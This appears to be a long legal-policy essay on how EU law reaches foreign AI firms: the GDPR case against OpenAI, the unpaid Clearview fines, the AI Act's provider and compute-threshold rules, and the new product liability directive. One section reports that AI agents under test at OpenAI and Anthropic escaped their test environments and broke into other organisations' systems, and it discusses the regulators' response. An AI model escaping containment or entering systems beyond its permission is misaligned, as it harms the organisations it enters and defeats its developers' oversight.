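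The fine took much longer. The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024, decided the case on 2 November and announced a €15 million penalty on 20 December. Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024) reports the main finding, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis. The Garante also faulted OpenAI for having no age checks, not reporting the March 2023 fault to it and not running an information campaign it had ordered. It told the company to run a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

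OpenAI had meanwhile gained an EU establishment, an Irish subsidiary it set up on 24 March 2023. The Irish regulator formally recognised it on 15 February 2024. This changed which regulator was in charge. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, the regulator in the country of a company's main or only EU establishment leads on any processing that affects several countries. The other regulators can object and contribute, but they normally cannot issue their own fines. If a company has no EU establishment, each national regulator can act against it separately.

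The Garante tried to divide the case by time. It sent Ireland the file on the breaches it considered ongoing and kept those it considered complete before February 2024. OpenAI argued that the whole case should have gone to Ireland.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, agreed with OpenAI on 18 March 2026 and annulled the whole decision. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. Under that opinion, if a company creates an EU establishment while a case is pending, the case moves to the regulator there, unless the first regulator has already made a final decision. The Garante had opened its proceedings lawfully in January 2024, but it should have handed them over a few weeks later.

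The Garante replied that the opinion concerned only continuing breaches. The judge noted that the Board had said such questions arise "mainly" with continuing breaches, which implies they can arise with others. She also thought it illogical to make the choice of who may hear a case depend on the kind of breach, since deciding that is part of the case itself. Other national regulators had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

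The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. It upheld the first of ten grounds and did not rule on the other nine, one of which disputed whether the GDPR had applied to OpenAI from ChatGPT's launch. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) pointed out that this had been Europe's only final GDPR enforcement decision on generative AI.

In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga argue that the ruling may leave no regulator with jurisdiction over the case. Italy has lost it, and Ireland's authority, which comes from the Irish establishment, may not cover conduct that ended before the establishment existed. Christakis and Monga apply the same reasoning to DeepSeek, which a dozen European regulators are investigating in parallel. If DeepSeek opened an office in one EU country a month before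 the first fine, every pending case could fail.

The gap may be smaller than Christakis and Monga fear. The 2019 opinion provides for a transferred case to continue under the new lead regulator, which would be pointless if that regulator could not punish the conduct under investigation. But the opinion is not binding, and they suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question. Until it does, a company under investigation has a reason to time the opening of an office to its advantage.

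### An office that takes the decisions

A company could easily abuse the one-stop shop if renting an office were enough to choose its regulator. The GDPR therefore defines a controller's main establishment as the place of its central administration in the EU. If another EU office decides why and how to use personal data, and has the power to have those decisions carried out, that office is the main establishment instead.

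An American company's European headquarters may run sales and legal affairs while the decisions about data are made in California. Under the Board's opinion of 13 February 2024, a European headquarters counts as the main establishment only if it decides why and how to use the data and has the power to have those decisions carried out. The company has to prove this. An address and a board of directors are not enough, as with the ECB's demands on the Frankfurt trading desks. If the decisions come from outside the EU, the company has no main establishment, cannot use the one-stop shop, and must deal with every national regulator.

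The Board adopted that opinion two days before Ireland recognised OpenAI's subsidiary, but the Rome judgment does not apply it. The judge classed the Irish company as OpenAI's "single establishment", a term the GDPR uses alongside "main establishment" but does not define, and did not examine what decisions the Dublin staff could make. OpenAI's European terms name the Irish company as the controller, but managers and engineers in San Francisco may well have decided what data to train on. If the Board's 2024 test also applied to a single establishment, Italy might therefore have kept the case.

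The Irish regulator presumably looked at the subsidiary before recognising it, and the other regulators that gave up their files seem to have been satisfied. Still, the rules reward a formal step just when a test of control would matter most. Regulators also benefit, because an Irish subsidiary has staff they can question and money they can collect.

### Clearview and the meaning of "monitoring"

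Clearview AI, an American company, has never sought that protection. It collects photographs of faces from the public internet and sells police and security agencies a tool to search them. In May 2022 Britain's Information Commissioner fined it £7,552,800 and ordered it to stop collecting British residents' images and delete those it had. Clearview had no office in Britain and no longer had British clients, although a few had run 721 searches while trying the service in 2019 and 2020. The Commissioner therefore had to rely on the rule about monitoring.

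*The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), a decision by Britain's Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals, describes how Clearview's system works. Programs crawl the web, copy the pictures they find and discard those without a face. They also save details such as the web address, the caption and the name on a social media profile. An algorithm turns each face into a list of numbers, called a vector, and stores similar vectors close together. When a client uploads a photograph, the system compares its vector with the stored ones and returns up to 120 likely matches. In October 2022 the database held over 20 billion images and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day.

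A lower tribunal ruled for Clearview in October 2023. It accepted that Clearview's work was connected to monitoring people in Britain, but held that the GDPR did not apply because the work served foreign governments' law enforcement and national security. On 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision. It held that the GDPR's exclusion covers activities that EU member states have reserved to themselves, and does not exempt a private contractor to foreign police forces.

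The Upper Tribunal read the monitoring rule broadly, rejecting Clearview's argument that monitoring means actively watching or analysing somebody and that merely collecting and sorting pictures doesn't count. The judges compared the database to a hotel with a security camera running in its lobby. The hotel is monitoring people even if nobody plays the recording, because it makes the recording in case somebody needs it. Clearview similarly gathers pictures of a person's work, friends and family and files them by face before any client asks about that person.

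The Upper Tribunal also held that a company can fall under the rule when someone else does the monitoring. Article 3 covers processing "related to" monitoring, and Clearview's database was closely connected to what its clients did with the results. Clearview objected that it could not know whether any client had ever used the database to follow a person in Britain. It conceded that it would be in "grave difficulty" if the case depended on the ordinary meaning of the words, but argued that courts should read a law narrowly when it applies abroad. The tribunal answered that the legislators had expressly written this law to apply abroad.

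On this reading, the effects test covers a supplier even if only customers in other countries use its product. It need not cover every company that scrapes the web. Clearview organises its data so that clients can identify individuals, whereas a developer that trains a language model on scraped text does not usually organise the text by person. The developer would have a stronger argument that it is not monitoring anyone, though the judges' emphasis on possible later use leaves room for dispute.

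Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three questions before the judges, as the campaign group Privacy International described them to the court: whether Clearview itself monitors people in Britain, whether its work relates to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states takes that work outside the law. The appeal fails if the answer to the first is yes. The latest ruling, from the Upper Tribunal, settled only that the Commissioner had the power to act. The lower tribunal must still consider whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was right.

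### Fines without payment

EU regulators had fewer doubts about their powers and went straight to penalties. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* records the French, Italian and Greek fines, and Fortune (2024) reported the Dutch one.

| Country | Date of fine | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| Britain | May 2022 | £7.55 million (about €9 million) |
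| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for ignoring its earlier order | May 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The EU fines add up to €95.7 million. In April 2025 a joint investigation by the newsrooms Solomon (2025) and IrpiMedia found that Clearview had paid none of this. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb still described the fines as unpaid, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reported that, three years after the Italian fine, a member of the Garante was working with the US Federal Trade Commission to notify Clearview of it officially.

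A European regulator can collect a fine from a company that has a bank account, an office or paying customers in Europe. Clearview appears to have none of these, and American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties. Clearview could therefore ignore fines totaling more than six times OpenAI's €15 million fine, which OpenAI had to guarantee in full while challenging it in court.

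Clearview has changed its system for an authority that could enforce the law against it. Two weeks before the British fine, it settled a case in Illinois, then blocked searches of photographs located in that state and stopped creating face vectors from new ones. It could try something similar for Britain or France, but only about 2% of its images carried location data in January 2022, so most pictures of Europeans would be unaffected.

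Regulators have also looked to hold Clearview's users and managers responsible. The Dutch authority banned the use of Clearview in the Netherlands and warned companies there that they could be fined for working with it. These measures protect people from Dutch users but not from police searches abroad. The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, also announced an investigation into whether Clearview's managers were personally liable, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*.

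In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its executives in Austria, where some privacy violations are crimes. A prosecution could use procedures that work across the EU, and the executives would risk arrest if they travelled there. This gives any executive who wants to visit Europe a reason to order the photographs deleted.

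## How the EU AI Act decides who answers for a model

Like the GDPR, the EU's AI Act applies to companies with no office in Europe, but it starts with the provider, whose name is on the model or system, rather than with whoever makes the decisions. The Act moves the provider's duties to another company if that company rebrands the system, changes it substantially or gives it a riskier purpose. The name on a product is easy to find, but it is much harder to tell whether someone else has changed the product enough to become responsible for it, especially when the product is a model.

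### Which companies the Act covers

Article 2 lists the links that bring a company under the Act. It covers:

- providers that place an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they have their offices
- deployers with an office in the EU
- providers and deployers outside the EU, if people use their AI system's output in the EU

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. The list does not include the location of the servers, so Company B in the hospital example gains nothing under the Act by running its model in Malaysia.

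The rule about output covers work that nobody sells as AI. Suppose a German hospital sends scans to a clinic in Singapore, which reads them with an AI system and emails back the results. Nobody has sold an AI system in Germany, but the Act covers the clinic as a deployer because the German hospital uses the output.

That rule applies to AI systems and does not mention models. A model's provider comes under the Act by placing the model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time. The European Commission counts offering a model through an API, a download, a cloud service or an app as making it available. Company A therefore placed its model on the market when Europeans could first download the weights, even if the download was free.

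A could instead publish the model under a licence that excludes the EU. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a system and sells that system in the EU becomes the model's provider. Company D might then have to assess the risks of a model that it did not train and probably lacks the staff to test. The guidelines ensure that someone can be held responsible, much as the oil-spill treaty does by making the registered shipowner pay, but whoever is responsible may have little control over the model.

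*Red Teaming AI Policy* expects some firms to stay out of the EU market so that the Act doesn't apply to them. It cites estimates that bringing an AI system or model into compliance could cost as much as €400,000. The developer of a popular model would lose far more than that by leaving Europe, so small firms with few European customers probably have the strongest incentive to stay out.

### How a customer becomes the provider

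The Act's heaviest duties for AI systems concern those it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or AI inside medical devices. The provider has to assess a high-risk system before selling it, document it, watch how it performs and correct or withdraw it if it breaks the rules. Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or anyone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system by doing one of the following:

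- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- making a substantial modification to such a system
- changing the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk

Mills (2026) points out in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a company becomes a provider if it sells another company's system as its own, which is known as white-labelling. A hospital that used an ordinary office chatbot to decide which emergency patients to treat first would also become a provider, with duties written for software companies. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its assessment and it affects the system's compliance or purpose, regardless of how much computing it involves.

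The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system. It must still cooperate and supply information and reasonable technical access, unless it clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of service can therefore free a developer from helping, and a customer who ignores that line takes on a provider's duties without the developer's information or technical access.

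Under Article 25, a company can take on a provider's duties through what it does to the system, even without knowing it, whereas a ship's manager takes on the safety code's duties by agreeing to them. The Article 25 approach follows control more closely, but it leaves regulators without a clear record of who accepted responsibility.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it. The duty already covers general-purpose models and will cover high-risk systems when their rules take effect. A model provider's representative checks that the provider has prepared its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. It has more duties than a GDPR representative but no power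 over the model. Some firms offer the service commercially, and Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who founded one of them, describes its work for model providers in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### What applies now

The Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By October one of the missing standards, on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

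| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the Commission's power to fine model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models released before August 2025 |
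| 2 December 2027 | Rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The Omnibus left the main links in Article 2 unchanged, but its new ban on intimate images takes some account of control. A system intended for another purpose still falls under the ban if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. According to the preamble, which precautions are reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system. A provider that keeps effective control through a website might have to follow up reports of misuse, which the publisher of an open-weight model could seldom do.

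### One-third of the original training

The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. They must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

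The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most capable and carries systemic risk, meaning that it could do large-scale harm across the EU. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Company A used six times that amount. It can argue that its model is less capable than the Act presumes, but publishing the weights would not exempt it from these duties, because the exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk.

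Under the 2025 guidelines, most companies that modify a model do not become its provider. A company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than one-third of the computation used to train the original.

Company B used 4×10^24 operations to modify A's model. If B knows that A used 6×10^25, the threshold for B to become a provider is one-third of that, or 2×10^25, and B used only a fifth of that amount. If B cannot be expected to know A's figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace the figure with the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. One-third of that is about 3.3×10^24, which B exceeded by some 20%, so the same modification makes B a provider.

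B may well not know the figure. A must record the computing resources used to train the model in the documentation it keeps for the AI Office, but the separate documentation for companies that build on the model covers matters such as its intended tasks, technical specifications and training data. B could still estimate the figure. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, and then by six. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 6×10^25 operations, or fewer if it uses only some of its parameters for each token. If A has published both numbers, B can hardly claim not to know the figure. B would also gain nothing by claiming this, because one-third of 10^25 is the lowest line that any model above the threshold could have.

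If B does become a provider, the European Commission expects it to document only its changes and the new training data. That limit is easy to apply to paperwork, but it is less clear how B could assess the systemic risks of its changes alone, since a danger may come from how the new training interacts with the old.

Cursor would clearly count as the provider of Composer 2 if it offers the model in the EU. If only a quarter of the training compute went into Moonshot's original model, Cursor used three times as much as Moonshot, which is nine times the one-third threshold.

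### Whether computation measures control

The threshold is easy to apply because a company knows how much computing it paid for and an inspector can check the bills. It also spares the thousands of firms that fine-tune models for small purposes, few of which could run the tests that the Act requires for the most capable models. A company that can afford a third of such a model's training can probably also afford the lawyers and testers it needs to comply.

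But a modification that uses little computation can still change a model's behaviour greatly. Fine-tuning the trillion-parameter model on 10 million tokens (roughly 75 long books) takes 6×10^19 operations by the same rule of thumb, a millionth of what A used. Researchers have undone much of a model's safety training with far less text than that. A modifier can therefore remove the safeguards that A spent months building and remain far below the threshold.

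The line also rises with the size of the original model. B could add 1.9×10^25 operations to A's model without crossing it, although that is almost twice the amount at which the Act presumes a model carries systemic risk. A company that trained its own model from scratch with 1.1×10^25 operations would owe the full set of duties. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites critics who consider the Act's computation thresholds easy to game.

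The European Commission can depart from the compute threshold in its guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, and the Commission promises to assess each case individually. It could decide that a modification below the threshold was significant because it removed a model's safeguards and so raised the systemic risk. But the Commission would first have to find out about the modification, and a company that concludes from the guidelines that its modification is not significant has no reason to report it.

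If B is not the provider of the modified model, A remains the provider of the original and nobody answers to the Commission for the version customers use. If that version is part of a high-risk system, the system's provider has to answer for it. If it is part of an ordinary chatbot, few duties remain beyond telling people they are talking to a machine. The EU's new product liability rules depend instead on what stays within the manufacturer's control.

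### What B and D owe the hospitals

Software that advises doctors on doses is normally a medical device that an independent body has to check, so the Act will treat it as high-risk. D might argue that it sells only advice, which a doctor can ignore, but this looks weak because the Act's definition of an AI system expressly includes systems that generate recommendations. *Red Teaming AI Policy* warns that firms may put a person between the AI and the decision to claim that their product lacks the autonomy of an AI system.

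Who the provider is depends on the name under which the hospitals buy the system.

| Party | Model rules | System rules, if sold under D's name | System rules, if sold under B's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Provider of the original model | None | None |
| B | Provider only if its change is significant | Supplier to D | Provider |
| C | None | None, or a supplier | None, or a supplier |
| D | Normally none | Provider | Importer |
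| Hospital | None | Deployer | Deployer |

If the system carries D's name, D must manage its risks, make sure doctors can oversee and overrule it, keep technical records and report serious incidents. To do this, D needs to know what B changed. B must give D the documentation required of a model provider only if its modification is significant enough to make B one. Otherwise D has to rely on Article 25, which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. D should settle these terms before it signs with B, because it will have little leverage afterwards.

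If the system carries B's name, B is the provider even though it has no office in Europe. D is then the importer and may not sell the system until it has checked that B has completed the assessment, prepared the documents and appointed a representative. If B served the hospitals directly over the internet, B would still come under the Act, but its representative would be the only one nearby for German officials to question.

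The hospital has to follow the instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it. If the hospital has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. The hospital may be the first to notice a bad dose, and it can stop using the system the same day.

Few of these duties apply yet. For medical devices they start on 2 August 2028, and by August 2027 the Commission must specify where the device rules already give equal protection, so that it can limit the AI Act's requirements. If D lawfully sells at least one unit before the 2028 date, it may keep selling the same type of system without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. D does not fully control this, because B could alter the model at any time and bring D's system under the full rules. Until the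 full rules apply, the EU's medical device law remains the main safeguard.

### Inspecting a model and taking it off the market

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are already in force. Under Article 91, it can require a provider to hand over documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself, or have independent experts do so, if that material is not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate systemic risks.

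Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has raised serious concern about, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same fines apply to a provider that breaks its duties, withholds information or refuses access to the model.

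*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out how evaluations work. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Inspectors may ask for the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and any level of access that the provider's own employees have. They may also inspect and change the state of the system while using it. The Commission can make the provider switch off logging of what the inspectors do, which prevents the company from learning which questions they ask.

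Such a request applies wherever the model is hosted. If B were the provider of its modified model, it would have to arrange access to the machines it rents from C in Malaysia. C has no duty to the Commission, so B's contract with C would need to allow inspections. A shortage of staff may limit inspections more than the law does. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

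A company that receives preliminary findings has at least 21 days to reply before the Commission can fine it. The Commission can act faster if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a breach seems likely at first sight. It can then keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings. The Commission wrote this power into the implementing regulation weeks after an American order had taken two Claude models offline.

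Withdrawal works for a closed model as long as its provider obeys. A's model has open weights, so B's copy would keep running even if A withdrew the original. To have B's copy withdrawn, the Commission would need B to count as the provider of the modified model, which depends on whether B's changes crossed the one-third line.

National authorities can also act against the system instead of the model. German officials could order D to correct, withdraw or recall the hospital system. If B sold the system directly and ignored their orders, EU product safety law would let them order internet companies to block access to B's service, as a last resort against a serious risk. Blocking access would protect German patients without stopping the model anywhere else.

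The Omnibus moves some supervision to the AI Office in Brussels, which now has sole authority over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider, or companies within the same undertaking, made both the model and the system. In EU law, "undertaking" normally means an economic unit, however many legal entities it contains, so a group cannot avoid the AI Office's supervision by putting its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another. National authorities still supervise some sectors that have their own supervisors, as well as deployers outside the group, such as hospitals.

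### AI agents that left their test environments

The first real test of these powers concerns models that were not on sale. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got out of their test environments. OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's entered the systems of three organisations.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, Mätzler reported. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 9 October the European Commission convened its panel of independent scientists to discuss loss of control over models.

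On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the two companies over the break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, says that both had volunteered documents and that the AI Office sent requests for information after judging the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed in a speech on 14 October that requests had gone out about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. She did not name the companies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

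On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg only that it was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has therefore confirmed that it questioned both companies, but it has not accused either of breaking the law.

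The companies' best defence is in Article 2, which excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. A separate exemption covers AI developed solely for scientific research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for development before their release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also thought it a stretch to claim that a company puts an agent into service when it escapes.

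An unnamed Commission official took the opposing view, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident also affected customers in the EU.

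The official argues that harm in the EU brings a model under the Act, but Article 2 contains no such rule for models. The exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines those as tests of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither company meant its agents to enter other people's systems. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines might support a better argument. Under them, using a model internally can count as placing it on the market if the use affects the rights of people in the Union. A break-in that exposed European customers' data could qualify, although the Court of Justice might well find that this stretches the words "placing on the market" too far.

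The Commission has a stronger case if it relies on sales. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, so both are providers regardless of what happened in the tests. A provider of a model with systemic risk must assess risks from the model's development as well as from its sale and use. The duty to notify the Commission can begin before release, as soon as the provider knows that training will exceed 10^25 operations. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and further work by the same provider normally counts as part of the same model. If an escaped agent shared its pre-training with a model already on sale, the Commission could argue that the provider's duties covered the agent throughout.

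Bloomberg's sources described a case along these lines, in which the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The lawyers' objection is weaker against this theory, because it concerns a seller's duties and not the testing itself. The companies would still have a defence on the facts, since the Act requires providers to assess and reduce risks, and an accident does not by itself prove that they failed to. They could also argue that entering a few organisations' systems is not the large-scale harm that "systemic risk" means. The Commission reportedly asked whether the agents had hit organisations based in the EU. The answer could decide the case if harm in the EU is what makes the Act apply. Otherwise, it would be evidence of how serious the risk was for Europe.

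Virkkunen maintained in October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). The Commission had also listed loss of control among the risks that providers of the most capable models must address (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). These rules apply to companies that sell such models in Europe. If a laboratory that sold nothing there lost control of an agent, the Commission would have to persuade the Court of Justice that harm alone was enough for the Act to apply. If it failed, European victims could rely only on computer crime law and claims for damages.

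## Who pays under the EU's new product liability law

The AI Act lets officials fine a provider or take a system off the market, but an injured patient's right to compensation comes from product liability law. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software was covered. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet from a server in another country. The provider of an AI system under the AI Act is a manufacturer under this directive.

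Only individuals can claim, so the hospital could not recover its own losses under the directive. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The directive does not treat information as a product, so the seller of an advice system might have a defence. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, although its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. Company D, which sells the hospital system, could argue that a wrong dose is only bad advice too. The argument looks weak, because the software calculates the dose for a particular patient and, according to the directive's preamble, software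 can cause damage when it runs.

### Four days and 27 parliaments

The directive applies to products that reach the EU market, or first go into use there, after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", while the old directive covered products from before that date, so neither directive covered products launched on 9 December. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026.

EU governments have to write the directive into national law by 9 December. In August, the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three member states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken only first steps and five with no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Austria had finished consulting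 on a draft by mid-November, but its parliament still had no government bill on 4 December.

In a country that misses the deadline, a patient cannot sue a company on the directive alone. The patient would have to use the older national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, or claim damages from the state for the delay. The hospitals in the example are in Germany, so this problem would not arise if D started selling the system there in January 2027.

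### What stays within the manufacturer's control

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. That made sense for a kettle, which the factory never sees again, but software companies can change their products every night. The directive therefore takes the defence away for as long as the product is within the "manufacturer's control", which it defines by two alternatives:

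- the manufacturer adds or supplies a component, such as a software update, or modifies the product, or lets someone else do so
- the manufacturer is able to supply updates, itself or through another company

As long as a manufacturer can supply updates for a product, it is liable for later defects that come from the software, from an update or from the lack of an update needed for safety, even if it never supplies one. The manufacturer is also liable for later defects that come from a connected digital service the product needs to work, if it supplies that service or has agreed to it.

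Suppose that in June 2027 Company B, which runs the modified model from rented servers in Malaysia, changes the model overnight, and it starts to misjudge doses for children. D did not write the change and may not have heard about it. But D had agreed that B would keep the model up to date, so the change was within D's control as the directive defines it, and D is liable. The directive's definition of control is broader than operational control, since D could not have stopped B that night.

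Under this definition, a manufacturer does not consent to a third party's component merely by making it technically possible to connect one. It is not liable for injuries caused by a customer's failure to install a safety update. The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer that could have issued one and did not may have to pay for an injury the update would have prevented.

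The developer of a closed model, who can repair it for every customer at once, is therefore liable for more than a developer who publishes the weights and can only offer a better version. This is fair because the first developer can prevent more harm. The difference does give companies a reason to hand over a product and keep no control over it, though few would give up the income from a service they run themselves.

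### Remaking someone else's product

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into use, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Where product safety law already defines a substantial change, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, that definition applies. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new danger or increases an existing one. The amount of computation is irrelevant, so B could stay below the AI Act guidelines' one-third threshold and still be liable to the patient as a manufacturer.

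A company that modifies a product avoids liability if it proves that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. For example, a company that fits a new motor to an old washing machine can prove this if the door lock fails. If Company B fine-tunes Company A's model, it would struggle to identify an unaffected part, because fine-tuning usually adjusts weights throughout the model. Its best evidence would be that Company A's original model gives the same wrong answer to the same question.

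A product also stays within the manufacturer's control when the manufacturer authorises someone to modify it, and an open-weight licence such as A's normally authorises everybody. Read literally, this rule could make A liable for anyone's changes to its model. A court would more likely require A to have consented to a particular company's changes, by analogy with the rule that a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it possible. No court has yet ruled on this.

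### A defendant inside the EU

The patient might win a judgment against B in a German court, but would then have to persuade a court in Singapore to enforce it. In the directive's preamble, the European Union's legislators explain that injured people need an enforceable claim when the manufacturer is outside the EU. The foreign manufacturer stays liable, and the directive adds other defendants in a fixed order:

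1. The importer, which puts the foreign product on the EU market, and the authorised representative that the manufacturer has appointed in the EU. The patient may sue either or both.
2. A fulfilment service provider, if the EU has neither an importer nor a representative for the product. This is a company that does at least two of four jobs (storing, packing, addressing and dispatching) for goods it does not own.
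3. A distributor, if nobody can identify a liable company in the EU. The distributor escapes if it names one, or names its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request.
4. An online marketplace, on the same terms as a distributor, but only if an average consumer would think that the marketplace itself, or a trader under its control, was providing the product.

Denmark's draft law adds a separate rule that makes distributors pay unless they prove they were not at fault, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a law firm's survey updated in August 2026.

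This order suits shipped goods better than online software. If B sold its service directly to a German hospital online, there would be no warehouse and probably no importer, because the hospital would use the system itself rather than supply it to others. The marketplace rule covers only sales to consumers. The patient could still sue B's authorised representative, which EU medical device law obliges B to appoint. If B ignored that duty, the only remaining defendant would be in Singapore. The directive allows member states to set up compensation funds for victims who cannot collect from anyone, but does not require them to.

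### The patient's claim

The patient's choice of defendants depends on whose name is on the hospital system.

| Party | Role if sold under D's name | Role if D sells it under B's name | Where the patient would have to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Maker of a component, unless the open-source exemption applies | The same | United States |
| B | Maker of a component | Manufacturer | Singapore |
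| C | Liable at most for faults in its hosting | The same | Malaysia |
| D | Manufacturer | Importer | Germany |
| Hospital | None | None | Germany, under other law |

Either way, the patient can sue D at home for the whole amount. D cannot reduce the payment by arguing that the doctor should have noticed the mistake, because another party's failings do not lower a manufacturer's or importer's liability to the victim. The patient can also sue the hospital for negligent treatment under ordinary German law.

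The patient has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order D to disclose relevant evidence, and if D fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the system broke a mandatory safety rule, for example by lacking legally required logs. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only needs to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and does not have to explain how the model works.

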